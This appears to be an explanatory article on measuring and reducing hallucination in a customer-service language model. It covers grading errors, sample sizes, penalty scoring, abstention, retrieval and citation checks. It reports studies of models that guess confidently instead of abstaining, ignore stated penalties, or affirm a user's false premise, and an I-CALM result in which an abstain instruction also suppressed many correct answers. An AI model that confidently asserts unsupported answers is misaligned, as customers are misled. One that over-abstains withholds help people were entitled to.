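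Accuracy alone can also mislead, as it did with OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA. In the original AA-Omniscience test, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. But their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, which implies that GPT-5 got about 49% of all questions wrong and Grok 4 about 39%.

The same caution applies to Gemini 4 Argon, which currently has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% on version 1.1. Argon was not among the top three for net score, so its net score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 49%, roughly ten points below Carbon's. The same 4% rate could come with accuracy close to that maximum, which would still be an impressive result, or with accuracy of 10%, which would be much less useful.

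### Errors by the grader

The grader can also be wrong. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because its marks agreed with human grading better than those of three other models they tried. Version 1.1 uses a different grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. Changing the grader can change scores even if the answers stay the same, so each change calls for a new comparison with human grading. In an August 2026 update that included changes to AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed a slight rise in scores across the updated tests to more robust grading.

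Some errors come from the grading instructions. Under the instructions in the original AA-Omniscience paper, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28. Another example accepts a height of 1.75 metres where the reference is 1.73, even though the stated rule requires numbers to match to the last significant figure. Such cases may be uncommon, but they matter when two models are only a point or two apart. The insurer's testers could find similar contradictions by having two people grade the same answers with the same instructions and discussing every disagreement.

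Grader error also distorts the size of an improvement. Suppose the insurer's model gives wrong answers to 5% of questions. The grader catches 90% of these, but it also marks 3% of all other responses as wrong. The measured error share is then

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.35%

If a change to the model halves the true error share to 2.5%, the measured share falls to about 5.2%, which is a reduction of about 30% rather than the real 50%. False alarms cause most of this distortion because wrong answers are rare, so the grader has many more chances to flag a good response than to miss a bad one.

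The testers can correct for this if they have estimated both of the grader's error rates from human grading:

true error share = (measured error share − false alarm rate) / (share of wrong answers caught − false alarm rate)

In the example, (0.0735 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) gives back the true 5%. The correction is only as accurate as the two estimates, and it assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both versions of the model. That assumption could fail if the new version writes longer or more hedged answers, so the human check should cover both versions.

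A random sample of graded answers will contain few that the grader marked as wrong, so the testers should draw extra answers from that group and adjust the calculation to match. As a rule of thumb, if people check 300 randomly chosen answers and never disagree with the grader, the true disagreement rate is probably below 1%. With only 30 answers, the limit is about 10%, which is larger than many of the differences the testers hope to measure.

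A grader from the same family as the model under test might also favour it. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of models from three companies for long pieces of work, where judges have to assess quality, but AA-Omniscience has a single grader. A grader has less room for favouritism when it compares a name or a date with a reference answer, though the reference answer can be wrong, as the corrections in version 1.1 show.

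### How many questions are enough

Even with perfect grading, a small test can't detect a small improvement. Hintsanen combined the instruction to abstain with an automatic check that blocks poorly supported answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the hallucination rate was 6% with the instruction alone and 4% with both. The test had 50 questions, so the difference was three hallucinated answers versus two. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 17% for three errors and about 0.5% to 14% for two, so the check may have helped, done nothing or made matters worse.

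The paper reports no significance tests and describes the experiment as a proof of concept that needs larger trials. Still, the instruction itself helped on these 50 questions, because a fall from 25 hallucinated answers to three is far too large to be plausibly due to chance. The experiment doesn't show whether the instruction would help as much with real customers' questions, since Hintsanen wrote the test questions to isolate particular situations.

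Testers can work out the required number of questions in advance. Suppose the error share is p₁ before a change and p₂ after it, and each version answers its own independent sample. The usual approximation for the number of questions per version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power. This means the test will find a difference 5% of the time when none exists, and will detect a real difference of the assumed size 80% of the time. For a fall from 10% to 8%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 questions for each version.

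| Error share before | Error share after | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | about 350 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 6% | 4% | about 1,900 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |

The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many. Confirming small improvements therefore takes a lot of work, especially if people do the grading.

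The insurer can test with fewer questions if it gives both versions the same ones. Only the questions on which the versions differ are then evidence of a change. Suppose a new prompt corrects the answers to 3% of all questions and spoils the answers to 1%, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8%. Detecting this would take about 780 questions, instead of 3,200 for each version if they were given different questions. If the prompt corrects 6% and spoils 4%, the net improvement is the same, but the insurer needs almost 2,000 questions because more of the differences cancel out. A short pilot can show which case is closer to the truth.

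Sampling error also affects published rankings. With 3,000 questions, Fable's net score of 46 has a 95% margin of about plus or minus three points, if the questions count as a random sample of all those the test could have included. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Both models answered the same questions, so the margin on the gap between them may be smaller than it would be with separate samples, but a two-point lead is still weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is better. Carbon's eight-point lead over Fable is much less likely to be due to sampling error.

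Running the same test again does not remove this uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues justify asking each question only once by reporting that scores barely changed over ten runs for a sample of models. The standard deviation was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which is half a point on the published scale. This shows that the models behave consistently on those questions, but not how they would score on different ones, such as those the insurer's customers will ask next month.

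Results for narrow subjects are even less certain. Version 1.1 has 42 topics, with an average of about 71 questions each. An error share of 22% on 71 questions has a margin of error of almost ten points either way, so a model that seems much better than another on one topic may just have had a lucky set of questions. If the insurer cares most about questions on flood damage, it needs several hundred of those, however many it has on other subjects.

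## Choosing a score that does not reward guessing

To compare two versions, the insurer's testers need a single score that combines the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Most published tests use accuracy, which treats an abstention like a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing when it is unsure, and some of its guesses will be correct.

OpenAI's explainer uses the example of a question about someone's birthday. A model that doesn't know the date and guesses "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" is certain to earn nothing. Over 10,000 such questions, the guessing model would make about 9,973 false statements, but it would also collect about 27 points and so score higher on accuracy than a model that always said "I don't know".

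OpenAI's accompanying paper, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, proves that abstaining is never the best response on any test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The paper also argues that guessing survives post-training because developers optimise their models for such tests. The proof is simple and hard to dispute, but the claim about developers is an argument from incentives, which the paper supports with a survey of tests, not an experiment.

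### How a penalty sets the answering threshold

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score from answering with a 60% chance |
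|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Accuracy corresponds to L = 0, and the net score in AA-Omniscience to L = 1. To get a chosen threshold t, testers set the penalty to L = t/(1 − t). OpenAI's paper gives this formula but lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, which must be a mistake, because 0.75/0.25 is 3.

The threshold applies to each question separately. A model that gets 95% of its answers right may still answer some questions with only a 60% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 3, each of those answers lowers its expected score.

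Other papers write the same rule with different numbers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later version of Kalai and colleagues' proposal, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. At any given threshold, all three versions rank models in the same order, but the gaps between models differ. With a 90% threshold, a lead of 0.10 on the scale where a wrong answer loses 9 is a lead of only 0.01 on the other two.

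### Setting the penalty from the cost of an error

L is how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, divided by how much better a correct answer is than an abstention.

Suppose an employee answers whenever the insurer's model abstains, which costs £5, so a correct answer from the model saves £5. If a wrong answer about a claims deadline costs on average £45 more than passing the question to an employee, including complaints and harm to customers, then L is 45/5 = 9 and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about office hours costs only £5 more, L is 1. L also depends on what happens when the model abstains. If the customer would have to wait a week for an employee, a correct answer is worth more, so L falls.

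The penalty for a wrong answer is a rough estimate, so it is worth checking whether a different penalty changes the ranking. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses a penalty of 4 for commercial assistants that answer from a company's documents, which means an assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. The same product came first at every penalty tested from 1 to 9. The paper comes from CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products compared, though its product had the lowest penalised score.

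### OpenAI's two models under different penalties

The SimpleQA results for o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) give these scores per hundred questions:

| Penalty L | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The two models tie when 24 − 75L = 22 − 26L, which gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true value could be between about 0.02 and 0.06. A small penalty for errors is therefore enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

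With a penalty of 1, however, both models score below a model that never answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so answering scored better than abstaining only if the penalty L was below about 0.85. For o4-mini, L had to be below 0.32. gpt-5-thinking-mini is a large improvement, but on questions this hard it still guessed too often for any use where an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good.

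### Stating the penalty in mainstream tests

OpenAI's paper proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, also penalize wrong answers and explain the marking in their instructions, as earlier versions of the American SAT did.

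If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a higher penalty will favour a more cautious model. If the penalty is stated, one model could adjust its caution to match and do best at every penalty, which Kalai and his co-authors call behavioural calibration. They credit earlier work with stating penalties too. The prompt in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), for instance, lists the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. One of its settings gives 8 points for a correct answer and takes away 1 for a wrong one. If refusing earns nothing, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 11%, so even a blind guess is worthwhile on a question with four options.

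Under the proposal, the maintainers of mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which checks whether a model can fix faults in software, would also adopt stated penalties. Nine of the ten popular tests surveyed in the paper mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A developer that made its model more cautious might therefore score better on a separate hallucination test but worse on most of the tests that attract attention.

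A small penalty for wrong answers may not change much. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared marking schemes for 31 models on three multiple-choice tests. One was the traditional exam rule, which deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with n options. With four options, the penalty is 1/3 and the confidence threshold for answering is 25%. A blind guess then gains nothing on average, but guessing still helps anyone who can rule out one option. This rule ranked the models much as accuracy did. Mainstream tests would probably need a higher penalty to reward caution.

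### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone asking whether their policy covers flood damage won't add a marking scheme, but the insurer can, because OpenAI's paper allows the threshold to go in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. A more serious problem is that models often don't follow the threshold.

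In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident, yet the models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The researchers then asked for each model's confidence and counted any answer below the threshold as an abstention. For penalties of 10 or more on that exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Their stated confidence carried some information but was too high.

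Moon found that wording can matter far more than the threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention or leave it unchanged.

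A rise in abstentions after someone adds a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the model is taking the penalty into account. A better test is to ask the same questions at several thresholds. If a model follows the rule and its confidence stays the same, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, Moon's models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model broke it on 40%.

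These models are small, and larger ones may respond better. Moon reports that in a later case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below a model that always abstains. Training may eventually help, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes how hard it has been to train one model to follow any threshold a user chooses.

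For now, the insurer would do better to apply the threshold outside the model, using confidence estimates its testers have checked against real customers' questions. The choice of questions matters. When Moon adjusted the models' confidence on one trivia set, TriviaQA, and then applied a 75% threshold to another, PopQA, the result was worse than always abstaining.

### Whether models will abstain too much

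A penalty could also make a model decline questions that it would have answered correctly. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. When the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, Llama-3-8B answered 0.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini answered 29%. The researchers then asked for a best guess on every question the model had declined. The instruction had stopped GPT-5 mini from giving 88% of its wrong answers, but also 53% of its correct ones.

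The I-CALM prompt instructs the model to state its confidence and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. It also tells the model that a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 only when p exceeds 0.7. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with this prompt and got 64% of those right, so it must have answered some on which its chance of being right was below 70%.

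The published rates for GPT-5 mini give these approximate results per hundred questions, with scores rounded after the calculation:

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 45 | 52 | 45 | −6 | −110 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 36 | 16 | −24 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 23 | 16 | 3 |

The plain instruction looks far too cautious when judged by accuracy. With a penalty of 1, it ties with I-CALM, and with a penalty of 3, it is the only one of the three prompts that scores better than never answering. Whether a model abstains too much therefore depends on the penalty. The penalised score already accounts for excessive caution, because the model forgoes a point for each correct answer it withholds. Llama-3-8B, which almost never answers, would score about zero at any of these penalties.

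### Unequal errors and reluctant developers

A single penalty applies equally to all errors, although a wrong answer about flood cover can do far more harm than one about office hours. Kalai and his co-authors at OpenAI agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a general test because harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They argue that a stated threshold is useful even if somewhat arbitrary, since the same rule applies to every model. That seems reasonable for a public test. The insurer knows more about its customers, so its testers can set a separate penalty for each type of question before they see any answers.

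The three categories are also crude, because a model can hedge instead of abstaining. Confidence-based marking, another of the schemes in *Check The Scoreboard*, requires a confidence level with each answer. A correct answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points at low, medium or high confidence, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Medium confidence is the best choice when the chance of being right is between 67% and 80%, and high confidence is best above 80%. This rewards honest confidence, but a wrong answer at low confidence loses no points, so guessing still raises the expected score. The scheme suits products that show users the confidence level, but would be a poor choice for one that presents every answer as fact.

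Developers may ignore the new scores. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* asks why competing companies would adopt a measure that draws attention to their products' flaws. Changing the mainstream tests would partly address this, because developers already want to do well on them, but the people who run those tests would have to agree to the change.

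If a test publishes the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, buyers can apply their own penalty for wrong answers, as in the comparison of OpenAI's two models. The resulting score describes how a model behaves when it hasn't been told about the penalty, and the model may do better with clear instructions. Do Rosario and colleagues deliberately tested products without mentioning a penalty, to measure their behaviour as sold. The insurer should test its finished product the same way, including any instructions it has added, because its customers won't mention a penalty either.

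## Giving the model sources to answer from

The insurer can also reduce errors by giving its model the policy to answer from. Retrieval means finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's prompt, and developers often call answering this way retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It turns an open-domain question into a closed-domain one. A model can't determine from its training alone whether a particular customer's policy covers a burst pipe, but with the right page in the prompt, it only has to find the answer there. Kalai and Vempala found no clear statistical argument that closed-domain errors must occur. Such errors are still common in practice because every step of retrieval can introduce some.

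### From question to cited answer

Suppose a customer writes, "My cellar flooded last week. Will you pay for the damage?" The system first turns this into a search query, using either the customer's own words or a model's rewrite of them. A rewrite can drop the detail that decides the case, for example if the customer also mentions renting the house. If the customer then asks "And the garage?", a query made from that message alone will find the wrong pages.

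The question may also contain a mistake. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters legal research tool. The user wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the US Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

Next, a search program ranks passages from the document collection. Simple programs count the keywords each passage shares with the query. Others convert the query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Both methods measure how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether it applies. In law, as Magesh and colleagues point out, a passage that closely matches the question may come from the wrong jurisdiction or period,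 or hold only under special conditions. The insurer has the same problem if the flood clauses in its home policy, its shop policy and last year's home policy have nearly the same wording. Passages that look relevant but aren't can also make answers worse, so adding more passages isn't always safer.

The system then copies only the highest-ranked passages into the prompt, so the model doesn't receive the rest. If the flood clause is on page 4 of the policy and an exception for cellars is on page 19, the prompt may contain one without the other.

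When the model writes its answer, it can misread a passage, merge two passages into a claim that neither supports, or cite the wrong one. It can also answer from its training instead of the passages. Magesh and colleagues suggest that this may happen when a special rule conflicts with a general one that appears far more often in the training text. A model trained on thousands of policies with a 30-day deadline for claims might write "30 days" even when the prompt contains the insurer's 28-day rule.

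Finally, a person or another model checks whether each cited passage supports the claim attached to it. Either can accept an unsupported claim or reject a supported one, and will miss that a passage is out of date unless given its date.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

If the model tells a customer that the deadline is 30 days, the answer alone doesn't reveal what went wrong. The passages in the prompt usually do:

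| Passages in the prompt | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| None gives a deadline, though the current policy has one | The search missed the right page | Improve the query, the ranking or the way the system splits documents |
| An old leaflet with a 30-day deadline | The page was outdated | Remove the leaflet from the collection |
| The current policy, with its 28-day deadline | The answer departed from the page | Change the prompt or the model, or check answers before sending them |

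The log therefore has to keep the query, the ranked list of passages with their dates, the exact text placed in the prompt, and the answer with its citations. For each wrong answer, an employee finds the passage that contains the right answer and checks whether it was in the prompt. If it wasn't, the employee looks for it in the ranked list. If it appears lower in the list, the likely problem is the ranking or the cut-off. If it isn't in the list at all, the likely problem is the query or a gap in the collection.

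In another example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The tool may have found the old case and missed the new one, or it may have found both and followed its training, which would contain decades of writing about the old standard. A user can't tell which happened, but the company could if it had more than a record of the answer.

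In doubtful cases, the employee pastes the right passage into the prompt by hand and asks the question several times. Better searching would have prevented the error if the answers become correct, but not if they stay wrong.

Some answers have two faults. When the search finds no deadline and the model writes "30 days" anyway, the search has failed, and the model did not report that the information was missing. The testers should record both faults. Otherwise the insurer may improve its search but keep a model that invents an answer whenever the search fails.

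### The legal research tools of 2024

Sellers of legal research tools once presented retrieval as a nearly complete solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested such claims with more than 200 legal queries. They preregistered the queries, or put them on record before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

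The researchers ran the queries on three legal tools (Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research) and on GPT-4 for comparison, then reviewed the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. The legal tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries, less often than GPT-4.

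The tools also differed in how much they answered. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the queries. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses, which include refusals and answers without proper citations, to more than 60% of the queries. At least 17% of all its responses were hallucinations, a rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI. But hallucinations made up more than two-fifths of its complete responses, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI.

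LexisNexis's advertisement could be literally true despite these results, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence next to it, or that a later court has overruled. The rates are out of date, since they describe products from the first half of 2024.

### HalluHard with and without web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose models and reuses 200 of the Stanford team's legal questions. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each opening question, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The instructions require a citation for every factual claim.

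A judging program extracts claims from each response, searches for the cited sources and opens their full text, including PDFs. It then checks whether each source exists with the details given and whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the three subjects with citations and sampled up to five claims per response. Code rarely comes with citations, so for code the program checks for invented packages, imports and functions, and a single one makes the whole response count as a hallucination.

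The hallucination rate here is therefore the share of claims that fail the citation check or, for code, the share of responses that fail, not the rate that Artificial Analysis uses. A true claim with the wrong citation counts against the model, and so does a false detail with the right citation. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but says the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although according to that paper the answers must not change over time.

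Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search:

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
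| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Both models have had successors since, so the effect of search is more informative than the absolute rates. On average, search halved the rate for Opus and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate rose by two or three percentage points for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions and for Opus on code. Sampling error alone could produce differences of that size with about 1,500 claims or 600 responses in each condition, especially since claims from the same conversation are not independent. Search probably made little difference in those two cases.

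The comparison also flatters search somewhat. Without it, the model has to cite from memory, and it can know a fact without remembering where the fact was published. Fan and colleagues report failed references separately for the research questions. Subtracting these from all hallucinated claims gives the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them. Per hundred claims:

| | Wrong or missing source | Real source that doesn't support the claim | Supported |
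|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6 | 46 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 45 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7 | 23 | 70 |

Search removed most of the invented references for both models. But with GPT-5.2-thinking, almost half of all claims cited a real source that didn't support them, about the same share as without search. Readers are less likely to catch these errors because the link works and the title looks right.

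One reason may be that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers. Opus's rate may therefore be lower partly because it chose sources that were easier to read. Someone who needs citations to the original research might not find Opus's answers better.

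In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose over the course of a conversation. The model's earlier answers remain in its input, and it can build on their mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. This gives the insurer a reason to run a new search at every turn and to keep claims that fail a check out of the conversation history. In coding, hallucination rates fell, apparently because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

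### Checking each citation

A model can give the right answer but cite the wrong evidence. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes CiteVQA, a test by researchers at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging about 41 pages each. The model must point to the exact paragraph, table or figure that contains the evidence, and it gets credit only if both the answer and the location are right.

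GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but 59 when the citation also had to be correct. The best of the twenty models, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, scored 76 on the combined measure, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, scored 22.5. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the rule could penalise a model for citing another paragraph that contains the same fact. Still, The Decoder reports that the Qwen model found the right page less than 58% of the time, which is too low for a careful reader to rely on its citations.

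CiteVQA removed documents one at a time to find out which ones a model needed to answer each question. The insurer's testers can do something similar with a sample of real answers by deleting the cited passage from the prompt and asking again. If the model gives the same answer, it may have used another passage or its training, and the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

Testers must choose between people and software for routine checks. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to extract and check claims from ten responses to research questions. The students took about ten hours to get through some 120 claims because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. HalluHard's judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9% of these judgements, and SAFE, an older program that reads only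 search-engine snippets, agreed on 81.8%. The sample is small, so the ranking of the two programs is uncertain, but there is good reason to expect full text to help, because the supporting sentence may be in a table or footnote that the snippet leaves out.

Software is much cheaper than ten hours of expert reading. For ten responses, HalluHard's judge cost about $0.11 in search fees, plus a larger amount for the model that does the judging. In total, it cost about a third as much as a general web-search agent from OpenAI and took about as long. The insurer's check should be simpler than either, since the passages are already in its log and the checker only has to compare them with the answer.

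### When retrieval helps and what it costs

Retrieval helps most with a short question that has one published answer. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. That is close to the maximum, because an estimated 3% of the test's questions or reference answers contain errors. In OpenAI's earlier results, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 22% without search. The models differ, so search doesn't explain the whole gap, but SimpleQA's questions are about arbitrary facts that a model can't work out and a search engine can often find.

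Giving a model sources helps less when it already knows the subject. OpenAI published measurements of its models' long answers with and without browsing. FActScore tests models on biographies, while LongFact-Concepts tests them on topics that many web pages explain.

| Share of false claims | Without browsing | With browsing | Fewer false claims per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FActScore | 24.2% | 5.7% | 185 |
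| gpt-5-thinking on FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 27 |
| gpt-5-thinking on LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 4 |

These are the company's own results for its own models. They suggest that the same search can prevent many errors or hardly any, depending on the model and the subject.

Google's FACTS benchmark gives less direct evidence for the same conclusion. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, accuracy on the benchmark's closed-book questions was 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. On the questions that allowed web search, the scores were 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. The two sets of questions are different, so the change in a model's score doesn't measure how much search helped it. But the gap between the best and worst of the three fell from 46 points to 11, as one would expect if search helps models answer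 questions they would otherwise get wrong or leave unanswered.

A model may also fail to detect that it needs to search. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. They suspect that an obscure real work leaves enough trace in the training text for the model to guess. When a customer asks about policy terms, the insurer shouldn't let the model decide whether to search, and can have its system search every time instead.

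Adding source passages to the prompt costs little in computing. If each question adds six passages of 300 words, the model reads 18 million extra words for 10,000 questions a month. At £2 per million words, that would cost £36 a month, about the same as having an employee answer seven questions at £5 each. Repeated web searches cost more and make the customer wait, because the model has to read one set of results before it can write the next query. Five rounds of two seconds each would add ten seconds. The largest expense is probably the staff time needed to keep outdated leaflets and policies out of the collection.

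### When the sources lack the answer or disagree

When the documents don't contain the answer, searching them can't supply it, and the model may invent one. *HALC-Bench*, by Dilmegani, tests for this with 204 questions that each ask for a figure missing from a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing a figure 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The test appears on AIMultiple, a commercial site, and covers only one kind of missing information, so it is weak evidence about which model is safest. But it suggests that even recent models can differ a lot in how often they invent an answer.

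When the passages lack the answer, the model should tell the customer so, perhaps after one more search with different words, and should not guess from what policies usually provide. It should say "I couldn't find a clause about cellars" rather than "Your policy doesn't cover cellars", because the search may have missed the clause, and a customer who is wrongly told they aren't covered might give up a valid claim.

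Models may handle contradictory sources worse than missing ones, as GPT-4o-mini did in Hintsanen's small test. That model is old, so the insurer would need to test its own model with both contradictory and missing sources.

Many conflicts between documents disappear once the prompt makes clear which one applies. The insurer can label each passage with its product and dates, and state in the prompt that a customer's own policy overrides a general leaflet. The model shouldn't simply use the newest document, because a flood in March falls under the policy in force in March, even if the insurer issued a new one in April. On the open web, the original law, paper or announcement is usually a better guide than the number of pages that agree, since ten pages may have copied the same mistake.

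If the rules don't settle the conflict, the model should show both passages and pass the question to an employee. It should also consult an employee when a passage looks like a misprint, such as a deadline of 280 days. The model shouldn't silently change the figure to 28, because 280 might be correct, but it also shouldn't present 280 to the customer without comment.

Testers can create cases of both kinds from questions that the model already answers correctly. First, they remove the passage with the answer from the collection and ask again. A good model should then abstain. Next, they restore the passage, add an outdated version with a different figure, and check whether the model still uses the right figure.

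## Training the model to be accurate and to say when it does not know

If the insurer's model still quotes a deadline after the testers have removed the passage that states it, improving the search won't help. Instructions may not help enough either, since many models answer too often even when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers. The remaining option is to train the model further.

### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

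Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further, in the same way as pretraining, but on a small set of chosen texts, usually questions with good answers. To teach the model to abstain, a developer includes questions answered with "I don't know". These have to be questions that this particular model can't answer, so the developer must first find out what it knows.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it doesn't need a written answer to imitate. The model attempts a question several times, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training program makes the attempts with higher rewards more probable. The grader can be a rule that compares answers with a reference, another model, or a probe that estimates likely error from the model's internal activations. In a common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the program compares each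 attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same question. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so that the model doesn't lose other skills.

### Why new facts can do harm

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) give the insurer a reason to be cautious about replacing retrieval with fine-tuning on its policies. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short factual questions and varied the share of facts that were new to it. They counted a fact as new if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts, across ten different prompts.

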